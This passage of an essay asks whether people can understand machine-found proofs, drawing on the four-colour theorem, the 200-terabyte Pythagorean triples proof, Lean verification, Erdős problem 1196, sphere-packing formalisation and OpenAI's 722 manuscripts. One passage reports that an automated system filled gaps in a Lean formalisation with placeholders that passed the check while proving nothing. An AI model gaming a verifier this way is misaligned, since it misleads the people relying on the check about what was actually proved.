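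Mathematicians understand why a finite list of arrangements is enough, how to test each one, and why passing the test rules it out. A patient person could test some of the smaller ones by hand. Mathematicians know that all 633 pass, but they know of no common reason why. Cutting the list from 1,834 arrangements to 633 reduced the computing time but did not supply such a reason, and there may not be one.

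### A proof of 200 terabytes

The most extreme case comes from a puzzle about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². The puzzle is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

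The proof that a colouring is possible is easy to check, because they supplied one and anyone can run through the triples. To prove the impossible half, they had to rule out about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. Their program worked out what each choice of colours forced. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue too, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². The program continued until some number could be neither colour, then went back and tried another possibility. It went through nearly a trillion cases and produced a 200-terabyte record. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, reading it would take about 400,000 years.

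People can follow any single line of the record, and they can partly explain why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825. That number is the largest in seven triples, one of which is 625, 7,800 and 7,825. In every colouring that works up to 7,824, the two smaller numbers are both red in at least one of these triples and both blue in at least one other, so 7,825 can have neither colour. But nobody can explain why this happens in every such colouring, except by pointing to the trillion cases. The obstacle is the number of steps, since a schoolchild could follow the ideas used in each one.

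### Checking with a small trusted core

A program can check such a record, so nobody has to accept it on trust. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp rechecked the triples proof with a program they had proved correct in Coq.

Coq and the newer Lean are proof assistants. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and a small part of the software called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. A typical rule allows "B" to be concluded from "A" and "if A then B". The kernel only checks proofs and doesn't search for them, so it can be small. Lean's runs to several thousand lines, and other programmers have written independent versions to compare with it. The steps can come from a mathematician, a search program or an unreliable language model, because the kernel rejects a bad step whatever its source. As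 in interactive proofs and Freivalds' test for matrix products, a weak checker can therefore verify the work of a strong source that we don't trust.

In OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that checking every line of a proof matters more now because AI can write arguments that look polished but hide the weak step, which such a check catches. Proof assistants also help with the division of labour that, according to premise 4, cannot be enough. Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out that large collaborations used to depend on human moderators to check contributions, a bottleneck that a proof assistant removes.

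People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and that the proof does not assume too much. Gonthier's proof is roughly 60,000 lines long, but someone who wants to know what it establishes needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, such as what counts as a map. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes problems in two attempts to formalise the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in Lean. In one, the automated system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. In the other, the proof was complete except for the two deepest results it depends on, which the team assumed. The kernel could not detect either problem, but someone who knows the subject can spot both without reading the whole proof.

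### What proofs are for

Mechanical checking answers Tymoczko's worry about whether people can know that such a theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why it is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth, and that mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well. He thought their job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs were one means of doing so.

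Thurston had seen in his own career that proving theorems does not always help other mathematicians understand a subject. In the 1970s he proved many results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and warning students away from it, because they thought he would leave little to prove. Thurston believed plenty of work remained, and he blamed himself in part for the departures because his papers had given proofs without conveying the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and the field grew.

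Thurston's colleagues had the same kind of mind as he did and could have learned his methods, as others later did. So a flood of correct theorems from one source can leave a field worse off even when its members are capable of understanding all of them.

### Erdős problem 1196

In spring 2026 an AI system solved a problem that specialists had been stuck on for sixty years, and the specialists then tried to understand the solution. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as the primes or the numbers from 101 to 200. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers *n* in a primitive set are large, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set cannot be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman had proved the best previous bound, about 1.399.

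Physics World reported that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave an Erdős problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with no other information. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The website Erdős Problems now lists the result as proved and verified in Lean.

Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others then worked out what was going on. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, restate the idea in terms of random walks:

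1. Start from a number and repeatedly divide it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. Each choice has probability log *p*/log *n*, where *p* is the prime in question. From 12, the walk goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each.
2. Every number on a walk divides all the numbers before it, so a walk can meet a primitive set at most once.
3. Arrange a collection of walks with a total weight of about 1, in such a way that the walks through each large number *n* have a weight of at least 1/(*n* log *n*).
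4. Add up these weights for all the numbers in a primitive set. No walk counts twice, so the total is at most about 1, as the conjecture requires.

Checking that the arrangement in step 3 is possible takes some calculation, but a reader with no training in number theory can follow the outline.

The specialists also worked out why earlier attempts had fallen short. In a blog post with the same title, Tao (2026) explained that much of the earlier work had implicitly used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. In its basic form, that walk gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1. It is increasingly biased towards numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small, a bias the new walk removes.

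The model's approach surprised people. According to Nature, commenters said that earlier attempts had begun by translating the problem into probability. The model kept the problem in terms of whole numbers, but Tao told the journal that its solution implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Specialists made that link explicit with the random walks in the published account.

They seem to have understood it well. They used the method to settle several other conjectures, including one about chains of numbers in which each divides the next, and to give shorter proofs of two known theorems. They know its weaknesses, such as that a walk can jump over a primitive set by dividing by 4 in one step. They also know that it doesn't work for a related problem of Erdős's about sets of real numbers that are only approximately primitive, because these have no exact divisibility for a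 walk to follow.

Some of this is weaker evidence of human understanding than it looks, because AI also helped with the further results. Alexeev and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.4 Pro proved the result about chains in an autonomous run and assisted with others. But they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, and for one theorem the main human contributions were the walk and two key lemmas. They had a first version of the paper within weeks of the original solution.

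So an idea can be very hard to find but fairly easy to understand. Number theorists had all the concepts they needed to solve problem 1196, and seem to have missed the solution because they kept dividing by the largest prime. The strong claim is true only if there are ideas that people can't understand even after someone has found them and explained them well, and this solution is not one of them. But it is short, and short solutions are the most likely to be easy to understand once found.

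### Proofs without readable structure

Machine-written formal proofs raise a different problem, because they can be correct and still nearly useless to a reader. The main dispute concerns Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack equal spheres. She solved this problem in eight dimensions in 2016 and, with colleagues, in 24 dimensions soon afterwards. Mathematicians understood and admired these proofs, and she won a Fields Medal in 2022.

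In 2024 the mathematician Sidharth Hariharan and several others began translating the eight-dimensional proof into Lean, using a detailed plan. Then Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., took over much of the work. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that with Gauss's help the eight-dimensional case was complete after five days, and the much larger 24-dimensional case two weeks later. Hariharan told Scientific American that his group had put two years into the project and had planned to use part of it for a student's thesis. A representative of Math, Inc. said the company had not fully considered the consequences.

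In April 2026 the mathematician David Bessis argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the result adds little to mathematics. Lean users build on a shared library called Mathlib, whose editors insist on general definitions that others can reuse. Alex Kontorovich calls turning a one-off formal proof into library material "canonization", and says it is extremely difficult and often changes the definitions or even the statement. The sphere-packing code had not gone through this process. Bessis asks who would merge 200,000 lines that nobody has audited into the shared body of human science. He expects formal mathematics to split into a readable layer and one he calls "Mathslop", which contains results people know to be correct through proofs no human has understood.

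He also doubts that anyone will clean up the code, because mathematicians give credit to whoever is first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, warned that AI companies would leave behind a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects. Thurston's colleagues had avoided foliations for much the same reason.

In *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Math, Inc. promises to keep the code usable and reports that Gauss has already shortened it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Shorter code is not necessarily clearer, but the company is now working with Hariharan and other experts.

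People had understood a proof of Viazovska's theorem for years, so none of this shows that the theorem is too hard for them. The Lean code is hard to read because nobody wrote it for readers. People know how to do canonization, though it is slow. Bessis thinks AI will eventually learn to do it too, but he rates the best current models' ability at barely above zero.

### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more optimistic about a future in which machines find the proofs. In an essay from February 2026, he imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AI. Mathematicians could read any of the books but never add one. Litt thinks they would be delighted and get straight to work. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, because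 the job is to try to understand things.

The thought experiment removes discovery and leaves understanding, which fits Thurston's view. It also assumes that the books are worth reading, which Litt had just seen was far from true. In a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians published ten small problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI companies a week to solve them. The models may have solved eight, but Litt says they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Mistakes were hard to spot because the models made them in places where no competent person would. Litt found that even the correct solutions often left the main ideas unclear.

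No mathematician could read the whole library either, but mathematicians already leave most of the literature unread. Bessis estimates that a typical professional reads a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. Mathematicians rely on one another to understand the rest, and on surveys and textbooks to condense it.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

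OpenAI did most of the early checking itself. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company found these problems in an internal audit and had published about half of the results without full verification. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, so what remains to be checked in those is mostly whether the formal statements correctly state the theorems. A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the results but did not endorse them.

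There was even less progress on explaining the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release summarized the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. People had edited the text of one result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays Melissa Lee's account in The Conversation of a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. Press coverage in the first days mentioned nobody outside OpenAI who had explained one of the new proofs to other mathematicians. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on understanding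 the results.

A few days is too short a time to tell whether people can understand these proofs. The proof of Problem 1196 took weeks to understand, even though it was one short argument and some of the best specialists in the world worked on it.

### Too few readers, or too limited a mind

One could read the events of 2026 as a delay in understanding. Park stresses that the wider field could absorb the unit distance proof only because experts had first reworked it. The same happened with Problem 1196. On this reading, mathematicians will also recover the ideas in the new manuscripts as they get to them.

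Proofs may arrive faster than experts can work through them, though. Tao divides solving a problem into finding a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He says that AI made the first two steps extremely fast for problem 1196, but experts still had to digest the proof slowly. Soon afterwards he wrote that mathematics was moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. Nearly twenty claimed solutions to Erdős problems were awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time, and this was before the 722 manuscripts appeared.

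Suppose each of the 372 groups takes as much work to digest as problem 1196, and that problem 1196 took eight people three weeks. The total is about 9,000 weeks of work, or nearly 200 years for one person. The world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians could manage that once. But if a similar batch arrived every month, more than 2,000 of them would have to do nothing else, and they would need to be the right specialists for each problem. A company can produce proofs faster by buying more computers, but training someone to read them takes years. The supply of readers may also shrink. Park reports that Harvard has cut its intake of doctoral students by more than half and that Chicago has announced a 30% reduction.

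The pessimistic reading may well be right about the total, since people could fall further behind every month even if they could understand each proof. That would be a serious problem, and it would support the weaker claim that understanding is falling behind. But such a backlog isn't evidence about the limits of the mind. More readers, clearer writing, or AI systems trained to explain their proofs well would shorten it. Such systems have already made school mathematics easier for people to check.

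The same shortage could affect research on AI. Park points out that researchers could decode the network that learned clock arithmetic only because they recognised the trigonometry it used.

To show that people are incapable of understanding a proof, and not just short of time, we would need a case where they had enough time and still failed. The four-colour theorem comes closest, because able mathematicians have had fifty years to look for a proof they can take in. They have not found a single reason that covers all the cases, and if none exists, a better mind would not find one either. Such a mind might hold all 633 cases at once, but it would be doing the same kind of reasoning with a larger memory.

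A better example for the strong claim would be a short, clearly written proof that a computer had verified but that specialists still could not explain to one another or use on a new problem after years of trying. Nobody has produced one. The Navier–Stokes proof might become a candidate once somebody rewrites it clearly, but it is only a month old.
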